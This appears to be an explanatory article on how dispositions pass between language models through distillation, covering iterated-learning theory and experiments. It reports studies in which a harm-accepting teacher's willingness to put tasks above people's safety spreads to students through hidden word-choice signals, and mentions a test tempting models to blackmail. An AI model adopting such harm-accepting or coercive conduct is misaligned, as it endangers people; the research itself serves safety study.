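# What dispositions pass from one language model to another through reasoning traces

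## What happens when one model is trained on another's reasoning?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Many of these examples now come from other language models. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this writing is called its reasoning trace. Developers can collect traces from one model (the teacher) and train another (the student) to reproduce them, which is called distillation.

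Developers distil to pass on a skill, most often mathematics, programming or science. But a trace also shows how often the teacher double-checks, how sure it sounds and sometimes what it approves of. These are dispositions, or tendencies to behave a certain way across many prompts, and a student may pick them up whether or not the developer wants it to.

Training one model on another's reasoning is common. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how developers taught the open model of that name to reason using about 2.25 million examples. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote most of the mathematics and code traces, and DeepSeek R1, from another Chinese company, wrote the traces for chat and safety prompts. Olmo's developers evidently expected the traces to pass on more than skill. For instance, they removed traces that named other AI developers or had "Chinese political values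 reflected in reasoning chains".

### One round of distillation

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used a round of distillation to test whether a teacher's attitude to risk would pass to its students. They prepared two versions of one teacher. When its task conflicts with people's safety, the harm-accepting version tends to put the task first, and the harm-avoiding version tends to put safety first.

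Tang and Yen began the round with 16,364 science and engineering questions unrelated to safety. Each teacher answered them with step-by-step reasoning. Some questions got four attempts, which gave different traces because a model draws each next word at random according to the probabilities it has computed.

Developers then filter the traces, usually keeping those whose final answer is correct. Tang and Yen did this, and also dropped every question that any version of the teacher had failed, so that all students would study the same questions. This kind of filter is easy to automate, but it checks only the answer, so a trace that sounds smug or anxious can still pass. Some developers instead give the teacher the answer in advance. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) showed the model Kimi K3 the recorded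 products of 40,000 chemical reactions and had it write the reasoning that leads to each one.

The student then trains on the surviving traces by supervised fine-tuning. It reads the question and the trace up to some point, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the teacher's actual next token becomes more likely. For a question x and a trace of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

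L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the student's probability. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the student as moving towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token. The student learns most where the teacher's writing differs most from its own. The loss has no separate term for correctness or tone, so the same rule applies to every token, whether it belongs to the calculation or to a passing remark.

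The last step is to evaluate the student on questions it has not seen, where it may not keep behaving like its teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on published distilled models by computing how probable each sentence they generated was for the teacher, for the student before training and for the student after it. On average, over 70 per cent of the sentences fell into two groups. The first group were clearly more probable for the teacher than for the original student. The second were about equally probable for both, but training changed their probability for the student, usually upwards. So distillation can strengthen a habit the student already had as well as introduce a new one.

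### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, so it never learns what to do after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab compares supervised fine-tuning to watching a chess grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

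The score is usually based on the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token the student wrote, the penalty is the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is about 2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, it is zero. The direction of the comparison matters when a small student cannot match its teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that forward KL, which supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text approximates, trains the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, and the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering.

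On-policy distillation takes little computing time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Qwen3's developers in which the method brought a model to 74.4 per cent on a mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, reached 67.6 per cent with 17,920 hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that model's developers trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to merge them into one student. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that there were more than ten teachers.

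Tang and Yen's result suggests that a disposition can pass to a student even when the student never reads anything the teacher wrote. They had their teachers score two students' own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, and then gave the students scenarios in which getting a job done risked hurting someone. One student avoided the harmful option in 28.4 per cent of cases after training on scores from the harm-accepting teacher, and in 35.8 per cent after training on scores from the harm-avoiding one. For the other student, the figures were 33.4 and 42.5 per cent.

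### What one trace can teach

Take an invented school problem. A baker makes 45 rolls, sells 27 and divides the rest equally among three shelters. How many rolls does each shelter get? A teacher might write:

> First find what is left over: 45 − 27 = 18. Now split that three ways: 18 ÷ 3 = 6. Let me check. 6 × 3 = 18, and 18 + 27 = 45, so it works out nicely! It is good that nothing goes to waste, though it would be kinder to ask the shelters what they need. Each shelter gets 6 rolls.

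The answer is right, so the trace passes the filter. A student model trained on many such traces could pick up at least five things.

| In the trace | What a student could imitate | Route |
|---|---|---|
| "45 − 27 = 18", then "18 ÷ 3 = 6" | The method: subtract, then divide | Visible content |
| "it would be kinder to ask the shelters" | A value judgement about how to give | Visible content |
| "Let me check" | The habit of checking | Form |
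| "it works out nicely!" | A cheerful tone | Form |
| "split that three ways", where another teacher would write "divide that by three" | Possibly a trait that has nothing to do with rolls or division | Hidden statistical signal |

Visible content consists of the statements in a trace, such as the sentence about the shelters, which a reader can point to and a filter can delete. Form is how the trace is written, meaning its order, length, stock phrases and confidence. A reader can't identify form from a single sentence but notices it after a few traces, and a program can measure it.

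The hidden statistical signal lies in small differences in word choice. Tang and Yen gave both of their teacher models the same beginning of a response and compared their most likely next tokens. At about 2 per cent of positions, the teacher that had written the response predicted the actual token and the other teacher predicted a different one. A reader of a physics solution would not connect the words at those positions with a willingness to hurt people. They were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one.

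In ordinary traces all three routes are open at once, so a student's resemblance to its teacher doesn't show which route the disposition took. Experimenters therefore often change the carrier, the kind of data through which a disposition passes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) passed on a preference for owls through bare lists of numbers, which contain no opinions and hardly any style. This isolates the hidden signal, but results from number lists need to be tested separately on reasoning traces.

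### How to measure a disposition

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity (their word for a disposition), which is what it tends to do. More of a capability is never a drawback, but a disposition can be too weak or too strong, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. A model with too little risk aversion gambles, one with too much never acts, and the right amount falls within a range that depends on the task.

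To measure a disposition, researchers give the student prompts that were not used in its training and that allow the tendency to appear. Some tests offer a fixed choice. In ManagerBench, which Tang and Yen used, the model runs an operation and must choose between its objective and someone's safety. Control scenarios put only property at risk, which helps distinguish concern for people from a general reluctance to take bold action. The form of a trace is sometimes easy to measure by counting phrases. Aneesh and colleagues searched for phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Before training, their student used such phrases in every trace. The teacher, Kimi K3, used them in 11 per cent of its traces, and after training on those traces the student used them in 13 per cent of its own.

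Measuring most dispositions takes judgement, so researchers use an automated rater, which is another language model that scores the responses by written instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, had a rater score the negative emotion in a model's replies from 0 to 10. Raters' scores are noisy, and in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) scored traits from 1 to 100 and counted a trait as stronger only if its score rose by at least 15 points, so that they wouldn't mistake variation between runs for a real change. They also scored coherence, because a model that has collapsed into repeating one phrase can still score high on the trait. It helps to check the rater's scores against people's, as *Steering at the Source* (2026) does.

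A student's score after training can be compared with its score before, but any fine-tuning shifts a model somewhat, so a careful study also includes a student that learned from a neutral teacher. In Tang and Yen's main experiment, with traces from the larger of their two teacher models, the neutral teacher's student always scored between the students of the two teachers with opposite dispositions. For one student model, harm avoidance was 31 per cent after training on the harm-accepting teacher's traces and 59 per cent after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's.

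Even then, a low score can mislead. Olmo 3 did not blackmail anyone in a test scenario that tempts models to do so, but the Google DeepMind researchers think it probably lacked the ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say existing tests often confuse disposition with capability in this way. They say the tests also often rely on a single average that depends heavily on which situations are included.

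### Tools for changing a model's behaviour

To test whether a disposition passes from teacher to student, an experimenter usually has to give it to the teacher first. The quickest way is a system prompt, an instruction at the start of every conversation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Another way is to add a steering vector to the model's internal activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to record these activations on responses with and without a trait, take the difference, and add a multiple of it to one layer whenever the model runs.

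Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning using about 67 per cent of the computation if the settings are right, though Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell behind when the student had very many traces to learn.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It minimises −log σ(β(a − b)), where a and b are the gains in log-probability of the better and the worse response over a frozen copy of the model, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The responses can be other models' traces. Olmo's developers found that further supervised fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B made their model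 worse, so they paired those traces with poorer ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO.

### From one round to a lineage

A student model can go on to teach another model, or even itself. After Aneesh and colleagues trained their smaller student on Kimi K3's traces, they had it write eight traces for each of the 40,000 reactions and trained it on the correct ones. These 47,492 traces covered only 19,668 reactions, so more than half of the reactions were missing from the next round of training. A limited sample like this is called a bottleneck, and a chain of models that each learn from data written by the previous one is called a lineage. Iterated-learning theory, which began with the study of how people pass on language, predicts that a lineage drifts towards the biases its learners started with.

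Much depends on where each generation starts, and Roe and colleagues tried two options. In restarted training, every generation starts from the same base model, so only the data connects it to its predecessor. In continued training, each generation also inherits the previous one's weights, so any changes from earlier rounds are still present when it begins training on new data.

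## What does iterated-learning theory predict for a chain of learners?

Researchers developed iterated-learning theory to explain why human languages share features that nobody designed. Each speaker learns from people who were once learners themselves, so whatever makes a language easy to learn can shape it again in every generation. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out mathematically how such a chain behaves in the long run. They expected the result to hold for legends, religious ideas and social norms as well as languages, and their model does not require human learners.

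### Data, hypothesis, new data

A learner sees some data and settles on a hypothesis about what produced them. It then uses that hypothesis to produce new data, which the next learner sees. In a lineage of language models, the data would be a set of reasoning traces, and the hypothesis would be a way of writing them, including habits, tone and values.

Every learner starts with the same prior, P(h), which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs: a hypothesis with a high prior takes little data to adopt. The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to reach. For a student model, it would come mainly from the base model and the training method. The learner combines the prior with the data by Bayes' rule:

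P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h | d) is the posterior, P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is right, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Griffiths and Kalish claim only that learning comes close to the result of this calculation, not that learners actually do it.

Only the data pass from one generation to the next. The chance that a learner adopts hypothesis i when its teacher held hypothesis j is therefore

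qᵢⱼ = Σ_d P(h = i | d) × P(d | h = j)

The probability that the learner adopts i is the sum, over every data set the teacher might produce, of that data set's probability times the chance that the learner adopts i after seeing it.

In an invented example, traces differ only in whether they include a check of the answer. Under hypothesis A, a model checks in 80 per cent of its traces, and under hypothesis B it checks in 20 per cent. The base model leans towards checking, with a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each student sees n traces from the model before it.

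If n is 1 and the trace includes a check, the posterior for A is (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86. If the trace has no check, the posterior is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27.

Learners can use these numbers in two ways, and the choice changes where the chain ends up. A sampler picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so it adopts A 86 per cent of the time after a checked trace. A maximiser picks the most probable hypothesis, so it adopts A every time.

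### Samplers return to the prior

The first case is a chain of samplers with one trace per generation. A model that holds B writes a checked trace 20 per cent of the time, so its student adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.39. A model that holds A writes one 80 per cent of the time, so its student adopts B with probability 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.26. Across many such chains, the share at A is stable when as many switch from A to B as from B to A. If p is that share, then 0.26p = 0.39(1 − p), so p = 0.6, which is the prior probability of A.

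Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. Suppose that one generation's hypotheses already follow the prior, so that a learner holds j with probability P(j). The probability that the next learner adopts i is then

Σⱼ qᵢⱼ P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) × Σⱼ P(d | j) P(j)

= Σ_d P(i | d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(d | i) P(i)

= P(i)

The first line substitutes the definition of qᵢⱼ and changes the order of the sums. The second uses the definition of P(d), and the third uses Bayes' rule. The last line follows because the probabilities of all possible data sets under hypothesis i sum to 1. So once the chain's distribution over hypotheses matches the prior, it stays there.

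A chain converges to the prior from any starting point if there is enough noise that any hypothesis can lead to any other in one generation. We can show this by comparing two chains, one starting from the real first teacher and the other from a hypothesis drawn at random from the prior. In each generation, the chance that both land on the same hypothesis is at least some fixed c > 0. Once they do, we can give them the same data and random draws, so they stay together. The chance that they haven't met after t generations is at most (1 − c)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. The second chain follows the prior in every generation, so the first chain's distribution must approach the prior too.

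Without noise this can fail. If two hypotheses never produce the same data, each learner recovers its teacher's hypothesis, so the hypothesis never changes along the chain.

The proof does not depend on the size of the data set, so a chain with a bottleneck of one trace reaches the same final distribution as a chain with a bottleneck of a million, only faster. With two hypotheses, each generation multiplies the distance from the prior by 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. For one trace, that factor is 1 − 0.39 − 0.26 = 0.35, and a chain that starts at B comes within 0.05 of the prior in three generations. For ten traces, the factor is 0.95, and the chain needs 48 generations. Developers train on far more than ten traces, so even if the theory is right, a lineage of five or ten models might show very little drift.

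### Maximisers can exaggerate a bias or erase it

A maximiser that sees one trace adopts A if the trace is checked and B if it is unchecked, because the probability of A after an unchecked trace is 0.27, which is less than a half. Whichever hypothesis the teacher holds, the learner adopts the other one 20 per cent of the time. The chain therefore spends half its time at each hypothesis, and the prior of 0.6 has no effect.

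With two traces, the learner can see one checked and one unchecked. This pair is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the learner adopts A, which has the higher prior. The student of a model that holds B therefore adopts A unless both traces are unchecked, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The student of a model that holds A adopts B only if both traces are unchecked, with a probability of 0.2² = 0.04. The long-run share of models that hold A is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90.

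Three traces can't tie, so the student follows the majority, which is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104 whichever hypothesis the teacher holds. The share at A therefore returns to 0.50. With four traces, ties are possible again. The student switches to A with probability 0.181 and away from it with probability 0.027, so the share at A is 0.87.

If the prior for A is strong enough, every learner adopts A whatever it sees. For example, if the prior is 0.85 and the learner sees one unchecked trace, the posterior for A is (0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.59, which is still more than half.

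| Traces per generation | Samplers, prior 0.6: final share at A | Samplers: generations from B to within 0.05 of the prior | Maximisers, prior 0.6: final share at A | Maximisers, prior 0.85: final share at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

For maximisers, the strength of the prior often makes no difference. In this example, any prior between 0.5 and 0.8 would give the same results as 0.6, so even a prior of 0.51 would grow to 0.90 with two traces. Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, report the same effect in a larger model from Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007). The model has 27 possible languages, three of which are fully regular. A weak bias gave each regular language a prior of 0.039, compared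 with 0.037 under no bias, and a strong bias gave it 0.1. Samplers ended at those values, while maximisers ended at 0.25 for each regular language under both biases.

Results like this explain why people often summarise the theory by saying that a bottleneck amplifies weak biases. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* limits the claim to "many cases". For samplers, the bottleneck changes nothing in the long run. For maximisers, it may amplify, weaken or remove a bias. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, gave maximisers three hypotheses with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When each learner saw one piece of data, the chain spent a third of its time at each hypothesis. When each saw two, the shares were 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03, so only the wider bottleneck amplified the bias.

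Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners choosing among 260 small languages. Four of these built their words from meaningful parts, and each of the four had a much higher prior than any one of the others. Maximisers who saw a single example adopted only those four, and the others began to appear when learners saw three or more. There is no exact general formula for what maximisers do when the hypotheses are separate options like these, so Griffiths and Kalish can say only that the chain should roughly centre on the hypotheses with the highest priors.

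It isn't obvious whether a language model is a sampler or a maximiser. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can count as a form of maximising. But a trained model doesn't have to commit to one hypothesis, since it can check its answers in 50 per cent of traces as easily as in 20 or 80. Griffiths and Kalish's result for samplers also covers learners who average over hypotheses when they predict new data. Smith and Kirby describe a range of learners who choose each hypothesis in proportion to [P(d | h)P(h)]ʳ. With r = 1 this is sampling, and as r grows it approaches maximising. A lineage of language models could lie anywhere along this range, so we can't use the theory to predict whether a weak leaning in the base model will stay weak.

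### Chains of people

Psychologists tested the basic prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar and had to guess the height of a matching vertical one. Students did 50 trials with feedback and then 50 without, and their answers in the second 50 became the next student's training data. A quarter of the chains started with data that paired longer horizontal bars with taller vertical ones, a quarter with the reverse, a quarter with a U-shaped curve and a quarter with random pairs.

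Earlier experiments showed that people find the first rule easiest to learn. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on it, whatever they started from. Three others settled on the reverse rule, and one didn't settle on any rule. These exceptions are consistent with the theory, because samplers should sometimes hold less favoured hypotheses. But nine generations and 32 chains are too few to show whether the proportions match people's prior, and the result would fit maximisers just as well.

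In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked participants to learn an invented "alien" language with words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. In the first generation, every picture had its own random word. Each participant studied the words for about half the pictures and then named all 27, and the next participant learned from those answers. Participants did not know they were part of a chain.

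After ten generations, the four languages had shrunk from 27 words each to 2, 4, 5 and 4. In one, "tuge" meant anything moving horizontally and "poi" anything moving in a spiral. Being passed down the chain had made the languages easier to learn, and some people reproduced their predecessor's answers perfectly, including those for pictures they hadn't studied. The languages had also become much less useful, since nothing in the experiment rewarded people for being understood.

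In a second experiment, the researchers added a filter that the participants didn't know about. Whenever one word stood for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures in the next person's training data. The participants' task was unchanged. The final languages had 16, 12, 12 and 23 words, and they developed a different kind of structure from those in the first experiment. By the ninth generation of one chain, the beginning of a word gave the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement, with one exception. Kirby and colleagues point out that if people had only been imposing habits from their native language, both experiments should have produced the same kind of structure.

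In a 2015 experiment, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced the filter with a real need to communicate. As *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes it, two people first used the language in a game where one named an object and the other had to pick it out. A new person then learned the language they had used and played the game with a new partner. By the tenth generation, the words had a clear internal structure.

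Ren and colleagues also re-ran that experiment's mathematical model, with four objects, four possible words and 256 ways of matching them. The prior favoured mappings with short descriptions. Using one word for everything took 18 characters to describe, compared with 43 for a systematic mapping and 56 for an arbitrary one. The one-word mapping came to dominate when learners only copied one another, but the systematic mapping did when they also had to communicate, even if the chain began with the one-word mapping. The communication game ruled out ambiguous languages, and the prior favoured the systematic mapping among those that remained.

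### What a correctness filter leaves to the prior

Ren and colleagues turned this pattern into a general claim about language models. In their version of the chain, a learner first computes its posterior from the m samples its predecessor produced. Then, in what they call an interaction phase, the learner attempts a task or someone filters its answers, which rules out hypotheses that can't do the task. Finally, it takes the most probable remaining hypothesis and generates data for the next learner. According to their Proposition 1, after enough generations the learner puts all its probability on a single hypothesis. This is typically a local maximum of the prior among the hypotheses that can do the task, meaning that its prior is higher than that of similar hypotheses, though perhaps not the highest of all.

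They prove this by comparing the chain with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm, but a shorter argument shows why it should be so. A maximiser picks the hypothesis h with the highest value of

log P(h) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₘ | h)

Suppose its teacher held hypothesis g. If m is large, the samples are a fair picture of what g produces, and on average they are more probable under g than under any other hypothesis. The shortfall per sample is the KL divergence of h from g. The learner therefore moves from g to h only if

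log P(h) − log P(g) > m × KL(g‖h)

A KL divergence is never negative, so every move raises the prior probability, and the chain keeps moving until no further move satisfies the inequality. A filter only removes some hypotheses. Ren and colleagues note that too wide a bottleneck slows the drift, which the inequality also explains, since it multiplies the KL divergence by m.

The argument assumes that the samples are representative, which limits how far we can trust the proposition. In the checking example, with a prior of 0.6, a run of unchecked traces can always push a maximiser from A to B, so the chain never settles at A. If the samples were perfectly representative, a chain that began at B would stay there, because moving to A would raise the log prior by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 but lower the log likelihood by 0.83 for every trace. The proposition describes a tendency, and it is least reliable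 when there are only a few sharply different hypotheses.

The closest match in distillation is the correctness filter. The hypotheses that survive it are ways of writing that tend to reach the right answer. If the theory is right, the prior determines whether anything else persists, such as the remark about kindness in the baker trace.

But the prior that matters is the one over the hypotheses that pass the filter. Suppose a base model assigns a prior of 0.4 to a careless method in a cheerful tone, 0.3 to a careless method in a plain tone, 0.1 to a sound method in a cheerful tone and 0.2 to a sound method in a plain tone. The two tones are equally likely overall. A filter that removes the careless methods leaves 0.1 for cheerful and 0.2 for plain. Samplers would then settle at one third cheerful, because the earlier proof still holds once the remaining priors are rescaled to sum to 1. Maximisers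 would tend towards the plain tone. The filter would change the balance of tones even though it tests only the method, because tone and method are correlated in this base model. If they were independent, the balance would stay the same.

Real filters are also less exact than the one in Ren and colleagues' proof. They remove traces, and a careless method that happens to reach the right answer still gets through. Some habits also affect correctness directly. Suppose that checked traces pass the filter 90 per cent of the time and unchecked ones 60 per cent. A model that checks in 80 per cent of its traces would then pass on a set in which 86 per cent have checks, and a model that checks in 20 per cent would pass on a set in which 27 per cent do. The filter would push every generation towards checking, whatever the prior. Under a correctness filter, the prior therefore determines a disposition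 on its own only when the disposition doesn't affect correctness and isn't linked in the prior to anything that does. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer who ranks answers for correctness might not notice other properties, such as conciseness, increasing at the same time, and they saw a similar side effect in their own experiments with language models.

### When learners differ or have several teachers

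The convergence proof assumes that every learner has the same prior. Restarted training fits this assumption well, but the proof doesn't apply to continued training, because the inherited weights change the prior from one generation to the next.

The proof also assumes that learners see only their predecessor's data. If every generation also sees the same outside data x, samplers converge to P(h | x) instead of the prior. In the checking example, adding a single unchecked trace by a human author to each generation's training set would lower the final share at A from 0.6 to 0.27. One trace has this much effect because it is added in every generation, while the first teacher's influence fades.

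Another assumption is that each learner has one teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extended their result to large populations, but each learner still learned from one randomly chosen member. Ferdinand and Zuidema had each generation of samplers learn from the pooled data of the one before, and found that with just two samplers per generation the chain no longer matched the prior. This happens because each learner expects its data to come from a single hypothesis. If one teacher checks in 80 per cent of traces and another in 20 per cent, about half the pooled traces contain checks, which neither hypothesis predicts. The mismatch with the prior grew with the number of teachers, but was small when the prior was weak and the hypotheses produced similar data. Maximisers were hardly affected, because those with the same prior and data nearly always choose the same hypothesis, so several act like one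 teacher who produces more data.

Developers often train one student from several teachers, as they did for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4. In such a pipeline, even a student that behaved exactly like a sampler might not drift towards its own prior.

The outcome is even harder to predict when learners have different priors. When Ferdinand and Zuidema mixed samplers with different priors in each generation, the chain settled at the average of what each type would have reached separately. They found no such simple rule for maximisers. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites 2018 work by Navarro and colleagues in which the learners with the strongest biases had the most influence on the outcome, which they summed up as "extremists win". If that holds for language models, a lineage that alternates between two base models could end up closer to the one with the stronger biases than to the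 average of the two.

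## Do chains of language models drift towards their own biases?

Researchers have tested the theory on two kinds of chain. In the simpler kind, the weights stay fixed, and each model reads its predecessor's output in its prompt and writes something for the next. Every learner therefore has the same prior, as the convergence proof requires. In the other kind, each generation trains on text from the one before, which is closer to distillation. In all of these experiments, the models passed on rules, numbers, news articles and other short texts, rather than reasoning traces.

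### Guessing rules and reading out priors

Ren and colleagues used a puzzle called ACRE, in which some objects turn on a light. The model sees a few groups of objects, with the state of the light for each group, and guesses a rule for which objects turn it on. It then writes new examples that follow its rule, and a fresh copy of the model guesses a rule from those. With five objects there are 243 possible rules, but as the chain went on, the model put nearly all its probability on one of them.

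To test whether the prior decides which rule the chain adopts, Ren and colleagues introduced a bias. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made the model more inclined to guess that the screen doesn't turn on the light. The chain adopted that guess faster when the hint was stronger, and more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence.

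The experiment then added an interaction phase, in which a program checked each guessed rule against the chain's eight starting examples and the model revised it. Two rules fitted those examples equally well and differed only on the state of the screen. For one version of GPT-3.5, the check raised the average number of examples the final rule explained from 5.6 to 7.4. The share of chains that ended with the screen "off" rose from 80 to 100 per cent. For Claude 3 Haiku, the number explained rose from 6.4 to 7.5, and the share with the screen off stayed at 90 per cent. This is what the theory predicts for a correctness filter. The check improved the fit to the examples, while the screen's state, which the examples couldn't settle, still depended on the prior. But the hint was in the prompt at every generation, so the experiment doesn't show that a chain would bring out a bias hidden in the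 model's weights.

Their acronym task is better evidence of that. In each generation, the model read the previous generation's acronyms and made up 20 new ones. Nobody hinted at what kind to write, but the chains moved towards acronyms that are also common words. One chain went from 20 per cent common words to 94 per cent. Even when a filter passed on only the acronyms that weren't common words, between 22 and 50 per cent of the new ones were.

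If chains converge to the prior, researchers can also use them to measure it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. A computer then simulated 10 flips of a coin with the predicted bias, and GPT-4 predicted again from the result. After 12 steps, most of the 100 chains had reached a coin that nearly always landed the same way. Experiments on people had found the same pattern.

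It would be odd if GPT-4 expected most coins to be so biased. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and repeats the proportion it was shown. If it sees 7 heads in 10, it predicts 70 in 100, and the next 10 flips might give 6 heads or 8. The number of heads changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10, and then it stays there. On average it neither rises nor falls, so a chain that starts at 7 ends at all heads 70 per cent of the time and at all tails 30 per cent of the time. The final distribution looks like the result of a strong prior, even though the model has none and the split depends only on the starting point.

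This suggests varying the starting point to see whether the final distribution changes. For GPT-4o-mini it did, almost exactly as the calculation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended with predictions centred on half heads wherever they started. When Cui and Yu asked about men's lifespans instead of coins, the starting point made no difference for any of the models. So a model can behave like a sampler on one task and not on another.

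The test can rule out a sampler but can't confirm one, because maximisers in a noisy chain can also reach the same distribution from any start. Cui and Yu also didn't test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could still reflect a real prior. For judgements about causes, Zhu and Griffiths also checked the prior by using it to predict answers that GPT-4 gave outside the chain. When the cause prevented an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.72 with a uniform prior. When the cause produced the effect, the correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.86.

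### Attractors in the telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models in 50-step chains, with each step's output becoming the next step's input. Each model had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

They describe the results in terms of attractors, which are values that a property moves towards from many starting points. To find one, they fit a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value. If the line were

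final = 0.2 + 0.5 × initial

then a text that started at 0.4 would also end at 0.4, and other texts would finish halfway between their starting value and 0.4. The attractor's position is 0.4, and its strength is 1 minus the slope, or 0.5. At a strength of 1, the initial text makes no difference. This method doesn't assume that the model has a prior or reasons like a Bayesian.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. The pull was weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they only had to continue it, so a model's own tendencies matter more when its instructions leave it more freedom. The attractors also differed between models. Texts grew shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 and longer in chains of GPT-4o-mini. In chains of Llama 3 models, the positivity scores split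 into two groups, which a single attractor can't describe.

The results after one step often predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from the previous text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a similar pull in a much newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and passed each through 100 steps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the texts' certainty ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start. By the end, all ten were close to 4.4. Texts that started out assertive still scored slightly higher (4.54) than those that started out hedged (4.29).

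Reasoning traces can also carry how confident a model sounds, so this bias is worth looking for in distilled models. Part of the effect may come from the instruction to share the "important parts" of the text. That could explain why hedges disappeared from a news article within a step or two, but not why the model toned down the most confident texts.

### Losing variety and changing disposition

Model collapse, the gradual deterioration of models trained on text from earlier models, is a separate process that can look like drift towards a bias. It usually begins with the loss of rare events. If a phrase appears on average in one passage out of 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 passages has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model trained on a sample without the phrase becomes less likely to write it, so the next sample is even less likely to contain it.

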